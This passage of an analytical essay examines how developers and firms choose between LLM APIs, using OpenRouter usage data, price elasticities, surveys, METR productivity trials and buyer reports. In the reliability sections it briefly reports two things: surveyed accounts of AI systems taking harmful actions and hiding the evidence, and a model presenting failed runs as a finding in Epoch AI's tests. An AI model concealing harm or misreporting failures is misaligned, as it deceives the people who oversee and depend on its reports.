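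utility = a·quality − b·price + f + a random part

Here a is how much buyers care about quality, b is how much they care about price, and f stands for every other feature. The random part covers differences between buyers and occasions. If V is the utility without the random part, and the random parts follow a standard bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the share of buyers who choose option j is:

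share of j = e^(Vⱼ) / (sum of e^V over all options)

Suppose a strong model has a quality of 60 and costs $5 per million tokens, while a weak one has a quality of 50 and costs $0.50. Let a = 0.1, and assume for now that both models have the same f. The strong model then gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 over the weak one from its quality and loses b × 4.50 from its price.

| b | Gain from quality | Loss from price | Difference in V | Strong model's share | Weak model's share |
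|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | +0.55 | 63% | 37% |

Both groups of buyers agree on which model is better and by how much, and differ only in how much they value $4.50. Buyers would choose the two models equally often at b = 1/4.5, or about 0.22. In a market made up equally of the two groups, the strong model would get 43% of choices, although neither group would choose it at that rate.

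The other features are a bigger problem. Suppose an observer sees the strong model win 63% of choices and knows from elsewhere that b is 0.5. Quality and price alone would give it only 22%, so its f must be 1.80 higher than the weak model's. That difference could come from perceived reliability, the company's name, habit or any mixture of them. The table compares four possibilities.

| Reliability | Brand | Habit | Share now | Share among new users | Share among new users who don't see the names |
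|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 0 | 1.80 | 0 | 63% | 63% | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 63% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 63% | 49% | 34% |

The current shares are identical in all four cases, so data on current shares cannot distinguish them. An observer would need to see what happens when something changes, such as when new users arrive who have no habits yet.

The same problem arises in real studies. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, fits a more elaborate logit model to 27 weeks of OpenRouter data. The model explains each product's share by its price, its arena rating, whether it is open or closed, and whether it is the newest in its series. A final term, ξ, covers everything else that affects demand, including perceived reliability, brand and habit, except to the extent that these correlate with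 the measured features.

### What users paid for in 2025

Demirer and colleagues conducted one of the broadest studies of this market. They collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and Internet Archive copies of its pages. They added company-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index runs from 0 to 100, but their paper gives most scores as fractions, such as 0.44 for 44. Only 49% of the models had an index score, but those models accounted for 87% of OpenRouter's tokens.

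Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of equally capable models by regressing the logarithm of price on index score, whether the model was open or closed, and features such as how much text it could take in at once. Across different versions of the regression, which covered 152 models, the coefficient for open models ranged from −1.91 to −2.46. Because price is in logarithms, these coefficients mean that open models cost 85% to 91% less than closed models with the same score, which the researchers summarize as about 90%.

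The discount applies to the price per token, and the gap per task can be smaller. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July 2026, cost 40% less per input token than GPT-5.6 Sol and 50% less per output token. But it used about twice as many output tokens as the median model on the Artificial Analysis index. Taboga reports that running the whole index cost $2,437 with Kimi and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of only 29%. Kimi was also less than half as fast as Sol. So some buyers who seemed to pay double for a similar score were paying about 40% more for faster work.

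Prices for a given level of ability fell steeply over the period, roughly a thousandfold in two years for models at the level of GPT-4, but customers on the whole didn't use this to pay less per token. The average price of input tokens stayed near $1 per million during 2025, while the median index score, counting each token equally, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Three of the four authors report the rise again in a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In a passage quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* (asator), they interpret it as firms buying better AI, not only cheaper AI.

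Many people moved to higher-scoring models when they could have kept the old quality and paid far less, which is good evidence that they value whatever the index measures. Even so, 90% of tokens in December 2025 went to models that scored about 0.6 or lower, while the top model scored above 0.7.

People also used higher-scoring models for some jobs than for others. From November 7 to December 6, 2025, the average index score of the models they used was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. A translator who picks a low-scoring model may know that it translates well enough, so the choice isn't evidence that the model is bad at translation.

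The price people pay for a model is a poor guide to how much an error would matter. Demirer and colleagues conclude that high-stakes work attracts higher prices, and their examples include search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank well in search results), where users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens. Legal users paid an average of $0.16, the lowest figure reported, although a mistake in a contract can cost far more than a badly ranked web page. A few large customers running simple legal jobs on a cheap model could have produced that average. Use in some categories was very concentrated. In translation, it was about as concentrated as if one model had 89% of the use and another had 11%.

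### How price affects choice

A good estimate of how buyers respond to price would help separate the two groups in the logit example. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% rise in price. The strong model's elasticity would be about −1.9 if b were 0.5 and about −0.2 if b were 0.1. Three studies of OpenRouter data estimate very different elasticities.

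| Study | What the study compares | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 |
| Lisk | Groups of one company's models, such as its flagships | −0.78 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Different hosts of the same open model | −1.11 |

Aubakirova and colleagues take their low figure as a sign that price matters little and that the makers of closed models can charge more for important work. But better models tend to cost more, so a comparison across models combines the effect of quality, which attracts buyers, with the effect of price, which deters them. These effects can nearly cancel out even if buyers care a lot about both quality and price.

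Demirer and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. They estimated a price elasticity of −0.55 when they ignored which model each host was running. It nearly doubled to −1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model, and reached −1.11 with further controls. Differences in model quality can't distort these last two estimates, because the hosts run the same model. But OpenRouter's software often picks the host for the customer, and it takes price into account. The elasticity between hosts also doesn't measure how many people would give up Claude for DeepSeek to save money. Demirer and colleagues called their estimates preliminary, and the journal version's abstract doesn't mention them.

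Lisk's estimate is closer to that question, but it depends on a guess about how many potential buyers chose none of the products, a figure that a logit model requires. Lisk assumed that they made up half the market. Assuming a third instead changes the elasticity from −0.78 to about −1.10.

Another of Lisk's results is more robust. When one product's price rose, its customers moved mostly to products of the same kind, open or closed. The average effect on products of the same kind was about 15 times the effect on the other kind. This ratio barely changed under different assumptions about the size of the market, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 49. Buyers apparently don't see open and closed models as interchangeable, even after accounting for arena ratings.

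Evidence from consumers is more limited. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if its price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. The price rise was hypothetical, and people may find it easier to say they would leave than to do it.

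### What happens when a new model arrives

New releases are more informative than a single set of usage shares because they change the options. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three releases from early 2025, and the later paper with Demirer covered more. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The same thing happened with Claude 4 Sonnet, although many people kept using 3.7 Sonnet.

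Other releases didn't visibly take users from other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became popular without a matching fall in similar models. Grok Code Fast 1, from xAI, took a huge share within a week in August 2025, while Claude 4 Sonnet stayed on its earlier trend. Grok's success is weak evidence of its quality, because xAI had subsidized it heavily and made it free in the coding app Roo Code.

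Fradkin treats cases like Gemini's as signs that a new model expanded the market, but they may partly reflect hidden switching. OpenRouter's daily total grew from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025, so a rival whose use stayed flat may have missed out on customers it would otherwise have gained. The switch from an older Claude model to a newer one is easier to interpret because use of the older model fell.

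Still, Claude users might move to the next Claude for several reasons. Sonnet may have been better at their work than any rival, or they may have trusted Anthropic's name. Their prompts and tools may also have been set up for Claude already.

Fradkin's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that quality scores and price don't fully explain usage. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark. Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet people used Claude more. Because Claude was worse on both measures, the logit model with positive a and b can explain its lead only if its f was higher. Fradkin suggests this could be due to better "vibes" for coding, branding or closer integration with coding tools. Gemini was also only a few weeks old, and its free version had usage limits, so some of the gap may have been temporary.

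The studies also disagree about how often people use several models. Fradkin found that popular apps such as Roo Code used a mix, but this may be because users picked the best model for each task or because different users each stuck to a different one. The Azure records describe individual companies, more than half of which used a single model in a given month. Most of the others gave one model over 90% of their use, which looks more like occasional testing of other models. Azure mostly offered OpenAI's models, so these companies had a narrower choice and less reason to mix.

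### How much did people use open models?

If open models cost a tenth as much at equal scores, their share of use measures how much the other features matter. Demirer and colleagues report this share inconsistently in their working paper. In the introduction, they say open models' share of tokens is consistently below 30%. In a later section, they say it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

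Other studies of OpenRouter support the lower figures. Nagle and Yue found that the share varied between 15% and 30% from May to September 2025, averaging 20.67%. Tunguz (2025) reported 22–25% for most of the year, with a brief mid-year peak of 35%. Lisk found 25.0% in data from late August 2025 to February 2026. The 45% figure is therefore probably too high, and about a quarter is a reasonable estimate for most of 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues' estimate of about a third by late 2025 is also higher than the others. Some of the spread may come from definitions. Lisk, for example, left out models that never reached the weekly top 30.

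### Why pay more for the same score?

Nagle and Yue compared open and closed models from May to September 2025. Open models scored on average about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and cost about a sixth as much, but they brought in only 4% of the revenue. After accounting for price and, in some versions of the analysis, benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones.

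Many closed models had an open rival that was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet people used it far more. When Nagle and Yue simulated moving all use of such closed models to cheaper, higher-scoring open ones, average prices fell by 71% and benchmark scores rose by 14%. Across the whole market, the savings would have come to about $25 billion for 2025.

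That figure is the amount people wasted only if nothing matters except price and benchmark scores, so that f is zero for every model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe the figure as a measure of how much the missing features are worth to buyers. They also found that some users could have saved money by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model, so part of the apparent preference for closed models is slowness to update.

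They list possible reasons but can't separate them. Some are benefits that buyers know about and researchers don't measure, such as better behavior in real products or a supplier to sue if something goes wrong. Others are mistakes or caution, such as not having heard of the cheaper model or assuming that nobody gets fired for choosing OpenAI.

Some direct evidence for unmeasured quality comes from *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models on their own computers. Members liked open models for their privacy, low cost and freedom from restrictions, but complained that the models generally lagged behind closed ones in overall ability. Their complaint carries more weight than the same complaint from OpenAI's customers would, because forum members want open models to succeed.

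Hosts of the same open model also charge different prices, which benchmark scores can't explain. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts that generate text faster tend to charge more. Some people therefore pay for speed, which benchmark scores leave out.

Models with equal scores may also perform differently on long tasks. Taboga discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model may learn the right steps without learning how to recover from a wrong one. If it has an independent chance ε of going wrong at each of T steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 1% and 100 steps, that is 63%. The problem would barely affect scores on a test of short questions. This could explain why some buyers avoid cheap models with good scores, but it is disputed how much distillation contributed to the leading open models.

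Trust and support matter most to customers such as banks, hospitals and public agencies. Taboga points out that they need a supplier that is legally liable and can show how it handles data, and a downloaded file of model weights can't provide either. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology companies, so these requirements probably explain less of the gap there than in the market as a whole.

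Privacy is a reason to avoid some open models and to choose others. A company may not want to send data to a host in China, where the law requires firms to cooperate with state intelligence. But it can use a Chinese model through an American host, or run the model on its own machines so that it doesn't have to send the data to anyone. Nagle and Yue suggest that people may avoid Chinese models because they confuse where a model comes from with where it runs, but their evidence is anecdotal. The forum members who care most about privacy run their models at home, so OpenRouter's figures don't include that use.

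There is limited support for the idea that habit keeps people on closed models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) followed OpenRouter accounts after they first tried a model. In the twelfth week, 5.4% of accounts that had tried a closed model were still using it, compared with 4.8% for open models. The gap should be larger if users of closed models had much stronger habits or found those models much better. But each account counts equally, whether it belongs to a person who tried a model once or a company that spends millions. The paper also tracks each model separately, so someone who moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 may count as having left.

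### The reversal in 2026

Soon after these studies, open models no longer looked underused. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of January 19, 2026, but 23% in the week of July 20. An undated post, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz), puts the open share at 69.1% of classifiable tokens. According to Park (2026), Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to a weekly peak of 46% by mid-2026.

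Some customers did switch to save money. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars. Brand and habit evidently didn't stop it from switching when the savings were large enough.

The change in shares doesn't show how many others did the same, or why. In the logit model, the closed models' share falls from 62% to 23% if their V falls by 1.70 relative to everything else. With the invented values a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, that drop in V could come entirely from a 17-point improvement in the other models' relative quality, a $3.40 increase in the price gap, or a loss of trust in the American companies that lowers V by 1.70.

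Most of the change in share came from new use. The four companies' closed models processed 2.9 times as many tokens in July as in January, while all other models processed almost 16 times as many. The closed models could therefore have kept every customer they had in January and still lost most of their share.

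## What do developers' own reports add?

Developers can say why they switched models and what went wrong with the one they left. OpenRouter's token counts, for example, show that much of its traffic went to open models in 2026, but they can't show why. Developers' reports reach the public in four main forms.

| Kind of report | Who answers | What people may gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Large survey | Developers who see the invitation and have time to answer | The publisher often sells tools or data |
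| Interview study | A few volunteers | Volunteers gain little, but may want to seem careful |
| Public account | Programmers who like writing about their tools | Readers, reputation and sometimes sponsors |
| Buyer survey | Managers with AI budgets | Managers may defend past purchases, and the publisher may own part of a company in the survey |

### Use and trust in 2025 and 2026

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey drew 49,009 responses between May 29 and June 23, according to ADTmag (2026). The share of developers who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84% in a year. Over the same period, the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%, as The Decoder reported in *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. The share who already used AI was 62% in 2024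 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

Stack Overflow changed the answer options on trust in its 2026 survey, so the apparent recovery in trust may partly reflect the new options. It reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% includes the 48% who trust output when they can easily verify it, and a developer who feels that way could reasonably have chosen "distrust" in 2025. Only 23% said they trust AI for many tasks.

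| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 49,009 | 30,903 |
| Use | 79% use AI tools, 47% daily | 70% ask AI for answers; 73% of those with coding assistants use them daily |
| Trust | 33% trust the accuracy, 46% distrust it | 23% trust it for many tasks, 12% don't trust it for most |
| Favorable view of AI | 60% | 62% |

The figures for use are also hard to compare. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process", but in 2026 asked about AI in the respondent's "role at work". Stack Overflow also says that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, though its blog post on the results suggests that this figure covers only daily users.

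Stack Overflow has interests in both doubt and confidence about AI. It sells AI companies access to its archive of human answers, which is worth more if developers doubt what AI produces without it. It also discloses that it designed a February 2026 survey in partnership with OpenAI. Its sample may be changing too, because 64% of respondents said they visit the site less for simple questions. The developers who rely on AI the most may no longer see the survey.

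JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tries to correct for such gaps in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) by weighting 24,534 responses by country, employment, programming language and use of its own products. The company warns that its customers may still have been more likely to respond. Weighting can correct an imbalance that the publisher can measure, but not a difference in enthusiasm among people who match on the measured traits.

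### How use can rise while trust falls

A developer doesn't need to trust a tool to save time with it. Suppose a function takes an hour to write by hand, while requesting and checking an AI's version takes ten minutes. If the AI's version is wrong, the developer throws it away and spends the full hour. With a probability p that the AI is right, the expected time in minutes is:

10 + 60(1 − p)

The average time is less than 60 minutes whenever p, the chance that the AI is right, is above one in six. A developer who expects the AI to be wrong half the time still needs only 40 minutes on average. But if checking takes 40 minutes instead of ten, p has to be above two-thirds.

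The 2026 results fit this explanation. According to Stack Overflow, 67% of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, where mistakes are easier to spot. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers depend on.

Average trust can also fall because new people start using AI. Suppose 60 of 100 developers use it and half of them trust it. If 20 more start using it and only four of those trust it, trust among users drops from 50% to 42.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Some of the new users may be using AI because their employers expect it.

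Frequent users seem to trust AI more. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 49% of daily users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. This could mean that experience builds trust, or that people who already trust AI use it more. Experience can also reduce trust, because a developer who tries AI on harder work will see more of its mistakes. The Decoder reports that most developers in the 2025 survey spent more time fixing AI-generated code than they had expected.

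### Felt speed and measured speed

Surveys can record whether developers think AI helps them, but not whether they are right. In early 2025, METR tested this in a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to Platformer, they mainly used Claude 3.5 through Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI.

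*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*.

Outside experts were even further off. Economists expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%, as quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

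Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study doesn't explain the gap between how fast developers felt they worked and their measured speed. AI may have made the work less tiring without making it faster. That would be a sensible reason to keep using it, but developers who reported saving time would be wrong about how it helped them.

The trial was small, and its participants knew their own code unusually well. In a blog post that takes its title from METR's paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a programmer says the result contradicts their own month of intensive AI-assisted coding. The programmer may well have been faster on different work, but the developers in the trial also felt faster, so that feeling can't settle whether the programmer was.

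The result is too old to show how much today's models help, but it matters here because these developers' requests would have counted in AI's favor in a usage log even while AI was slowing them down. Developers should find it even harder to notice which of two models makes them faster, because the difference between two good models is usually smaller than the difference between working with AI and working without it.

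### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect and a slowdown. Becker and colleagues also consider the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers and tasks never entered the trial.

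More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

This kind of selection can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. It then saves 25% overall. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, the trial will show a saving of only about 17%.

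The refusals are also evidence of revealed preference. METR offered $50 an hour for work on tasks that developers chose themselves, so those who refused gave up pay, which answering a survey doesn't require. But some may have refused because the rate was lower than the $150 an hour METR paid in the first trial. Others may simply enjoy working with AI, as one of the original developers said when METR invited them back.

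Becker and colleagues think the true time savings were probably larger than their estimates. That is likely, but the conclusion depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and participants in the first trial were badly wrong about this. The refusals are good evidence that developers wanted to keep AI, but weaker evidence of how much time it saved them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent up to eight hours making the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Comparing two models is closer to the choice developers now face than comparing work with and without AI. But because METR set a single task, the result may not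 apply to the work developers would choose for themselves.

### What people say AI is worth

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, asking them to estimate separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

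Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

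The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because it used an AI model to estimate salaries and some people offered more than they earned. Respondents also didn't have to pay what they offered. METR suggests that a future study could take away some participants' access for a month.

Self-reports can also change when people get used to a tool. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Models were improving during that time, so AI probably didn't become that much less useful. Developers may have started measuring the time saved against last year's AI instead of no AI, or the survey may have reached different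 people.

A developer can also be right about their own time but miss the extra work for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies, comparing companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but overall output rose by less. With AI agents, this was partly because colleagues spent longer reviewing code and sent more of it back for changes. Similarly, engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey reported more time spent managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

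Measurements from inside an AI company still leave some of this uncertainty. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

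### Rankings as a starting point

Interviews can explore a choice in more detail than surveys can. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer science researchers how they choose models and what they think of leaderboards, which are public rankings based on benchmarks or arena votes. Seven knew that companies can tune models for fixed benchmarks, but according to the study, all eight still used rankings as "weak priors", or rough starting assumptions that help narrow the options.

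This is a reasonable way to use a flawed ranking. A researcher who can't test all 600 available models can still test the five that look most promising, so the ranking only has to put a suitable model among those five.

The researchers had several reasons for choosing a lower-ranked model, none of which implies that it gives better answers. Five considered cost, and one of them relied mostly on free versions. Some stopped looking once they had a model that was good enough, then kept using it in later projects. Researchers who study language processing also had to compare their results with earlier papers, which can keep models as old as Llama 2 in use.

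Seven of the eight developers relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew rather than on rankings, and one estimated that 90% of their use came from recommendations. Another had chosen ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in their lab.

The study's main finding is less certain than it sounds. Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, so they can't have been using them regularly. Sadeghi and colleagues showed participants examples during the interviews, so some opinions may have been first impressions, possibly including the unanimous preference for arenas over fixed benchmarks. The paper also reports the mix of skepticism and use in six participants, not all eight. All the participants came through one Canadian university or its researchers' contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of possible reasons than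 of how common each one is.

### An investor's market shares

Buyer surveys cover company budgets, which public usage data mostly leave out. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published on November 3 by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%, according to the same report.

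Menlo invests in Anthropic. The report's web page has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market debut, signed "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". A report that shows Anthropic far ahead could attract customers to Anthropic and raise the value of Menlo's stake.

The figures may still be right. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US business decision-makers for the report in September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (财联社, 2026) reports that the respondents control more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is only about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates businesses worldwide spend on using AI, so a few large buyers could have a big effect on the shares.

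Menlo also interprets the results, saying that "money follows capability". This interpretation suits Menlo because it has invested in the company that receives the most money. But price also affects spending. Open models had 19% of business token use in the survey and only 4% of spending. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would make up about 4% of spending even if buyers thought the models were equally capable.

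Another buyer survey ranks the companies differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a VentureBeat survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building and running AI agents.

| Survey | What it measured | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of spending on model APIs | 55% | 31% | 9% |
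| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Share naming the company's agent platform as their main one | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Both results could be correct. A business can build agents on OpenAI's platform and spend more on Anthropic's models for other work. VentureBeat also counts each business once, while Menlo's shares give more weight to businesses with large budgets. Neither survey alone can show which company is "winning" among businesses.

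Payment records are a useful check because they don't depend on a manager's memory. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) describes data from Ramp, which provides company credit cards and expense software. In August the data pointed to a shift back toward OpenAI among US companies, but they cover only spending by Ramp's customers.

### Reasons, failures and borrowed opinions

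Developers' reasons for choosing a model can help separate reliability from brand and habit, which usage shares alone can't do. If a researcher says they picked ChatGPT because the rest of the lab used it, that choice is weak evidence of the model's reliability. A choice is stronger evidence if the researcher tried several models on their own test data and kept the best.

Reports can also describe failures that look like ordinary use in a log. METR's 2026 survey collected accounts of AI systems that had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence.

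But many developers may be repeating the same opinion. If the errors in any two developers' opinions have a correlation of r, then n opinions contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the reports of 1,000 developers have a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 10 independent reports. Surveying more people barely helps if they all read the same posts and follow the same colleagues. Shared excitement about a new model can also make their opinions more alike, and one researcher told Sadeghi and colleagues that excitement about each release soon gives way to disappointment. Brand loyalty can last longer. Developers who like a company may blame their own prompt when its model fails, but blame the model when a rival's model fails.

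Public accounts by individual programmers are especially likely to follow fashion, since a post about the newest model attracts readers. Unlike anonymous survey answers, they have a named author whose judgments readers can follow over time. Willison, for example, named the model he used every day and admitted that his doubts about the arena had begun as intuition. If a programmer also posts the prompt, the model version and the faulty code, other people can repeat the test, whichever company the programmer prefers.

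## Can usage show that a model is reliable?

Developers can report only the failures they notice, and only those failures can make them stop using a model. Whether usage is evidence of reliability therefore depends on how many of a model's errors its users notice.

### Three kinds of quality

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson separated qualities that buyers can judge before a purchase from qualities they can judge only by using the product. A shopper can see a coat's color in the store but has to buy a can of tuna to find out how it tastes. Economists call color a search quality and taste an experience quality.

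Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers often can't judge even after using the product, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so they can't tell whether the operation was necessary.

A model's price per token is a search quality, and its speed is an experience quality. Reliability can be an experience quality or a credence quality, depending on the work. Users can learn from experience how reliable a model is only if its failures are visible, appear soon and can be traced to the model.

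When a program crashes the first time a developer runs it, the developer usually notices the failure right away and can trace it to the model. A wrong figure in a summary goes unnoticed if nobody reads the original document. A security hole in AI-written code may stay hidden until an attack two years later, when the company using the code has already changed models. When an agent stops halfway through a job, the fault may lie with the model, the harness or the company hosting the model.

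### When the less reliable model looks better

Suppose model A makes an error on 5% of tasks and model B on 3%, and that users notice a fifth of A's errors and three-fifths of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 5% | 3% |
| Share of errors that users notice | 20% | 60% |
| Tasks that users see fail | 1% | 1.8% |
| Tasks with an error nobody notices | 4% | 1.2% |

Model B is more reliable than model A, but A's users see fewer failures. Over 1,000 tasks, A makes 40 errors that users don't notice, while B makes 12. Users would see fewer failures with B only if they noticed more than 36% of A's errors.

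Using the models more doesn't solve the problem. One person would need about 3,400 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 1.8% at the usual 5% significance level. A company that pools its employees' experience could reach that number quickly, but it would then be confident that the wrong model was more reliable.

Users may notice fewer of A's errors because A writes more convincingly, or because its customers do work that is harder to check. Some errors are also easier to overlook than others. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra presented failed runs as a finding, and a hurried reader could overlook a mistake like that much more easily than a missing bracket in a program.

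If customers use two models for the same work and check it with the same automatic tests, they should notice a similar share of each model's errors. The model they see fail more often would then be the less reliable one. Usage is therefore most informative when it comes from people who run thorough tests, such as programmers, and least informative when it comes from people who can't check the answers.

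### Staying with a model

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter users by the month they started using a model and tracked how many remained active. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were active in month five, and the figure was about the same for those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Groups that started later left faster.

The researchers call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. They suggest that some customers have a job no existing model can do and try each new model until one fits. These customers then build their systems around that model and stay with it. If so, an early group that stays is a sign of a jump in capability. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no such group, which the researchers take to mean that users never saw either model as a breakthrough.

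The difference between early and late groups is poor evidence of reliability, because both used the same model. It more likely comes from who the users were and what other models were available. People who start using a model in its first month may have been waiting for it, while later users may only be curious and have newer models to try. The comparison is also incomplete, because few later groups had reached their fifth month when the data ended in November 2025.

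Lock-in could produce the same 40%. The researchers say that customers' data systems and products become tied to the model that first solved their problem, which creates "economic and cognitive inertia". Suppose a more reliable model would save a company $200 a month, but switching would take $3,000 of engineering work. If the company expects to reconsider its choice in six months, switching would save only $1,200 by then, so it stays with the less reliable model. Its decision shows only that the expected gain is smaller than the cost of switching. In the logit model, too, habit and reliability can raise an AI model's share by the same amount.

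The study is also inconsistent about how hard it is to switch models. It takes the rapid growth of new open models as a sign of "low switching friction", but its retention analysis describes "high switching friction". Both descriptions could be accurate if customers who are still experimenting switch freely and customers with finished products don't. Retention is much better evidence of satisfaction when switching is easy, but the retention charts combine both kinds of customer.

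Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides some evidence that habit affects usage. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered its default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long delays. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a visible control to remind people that they could change the setting, but most kept the default. Some of them may have preferred faster answers. Still, if people often keep a setting that they can change with one command, they may also keep a model that takes weeks to replace.

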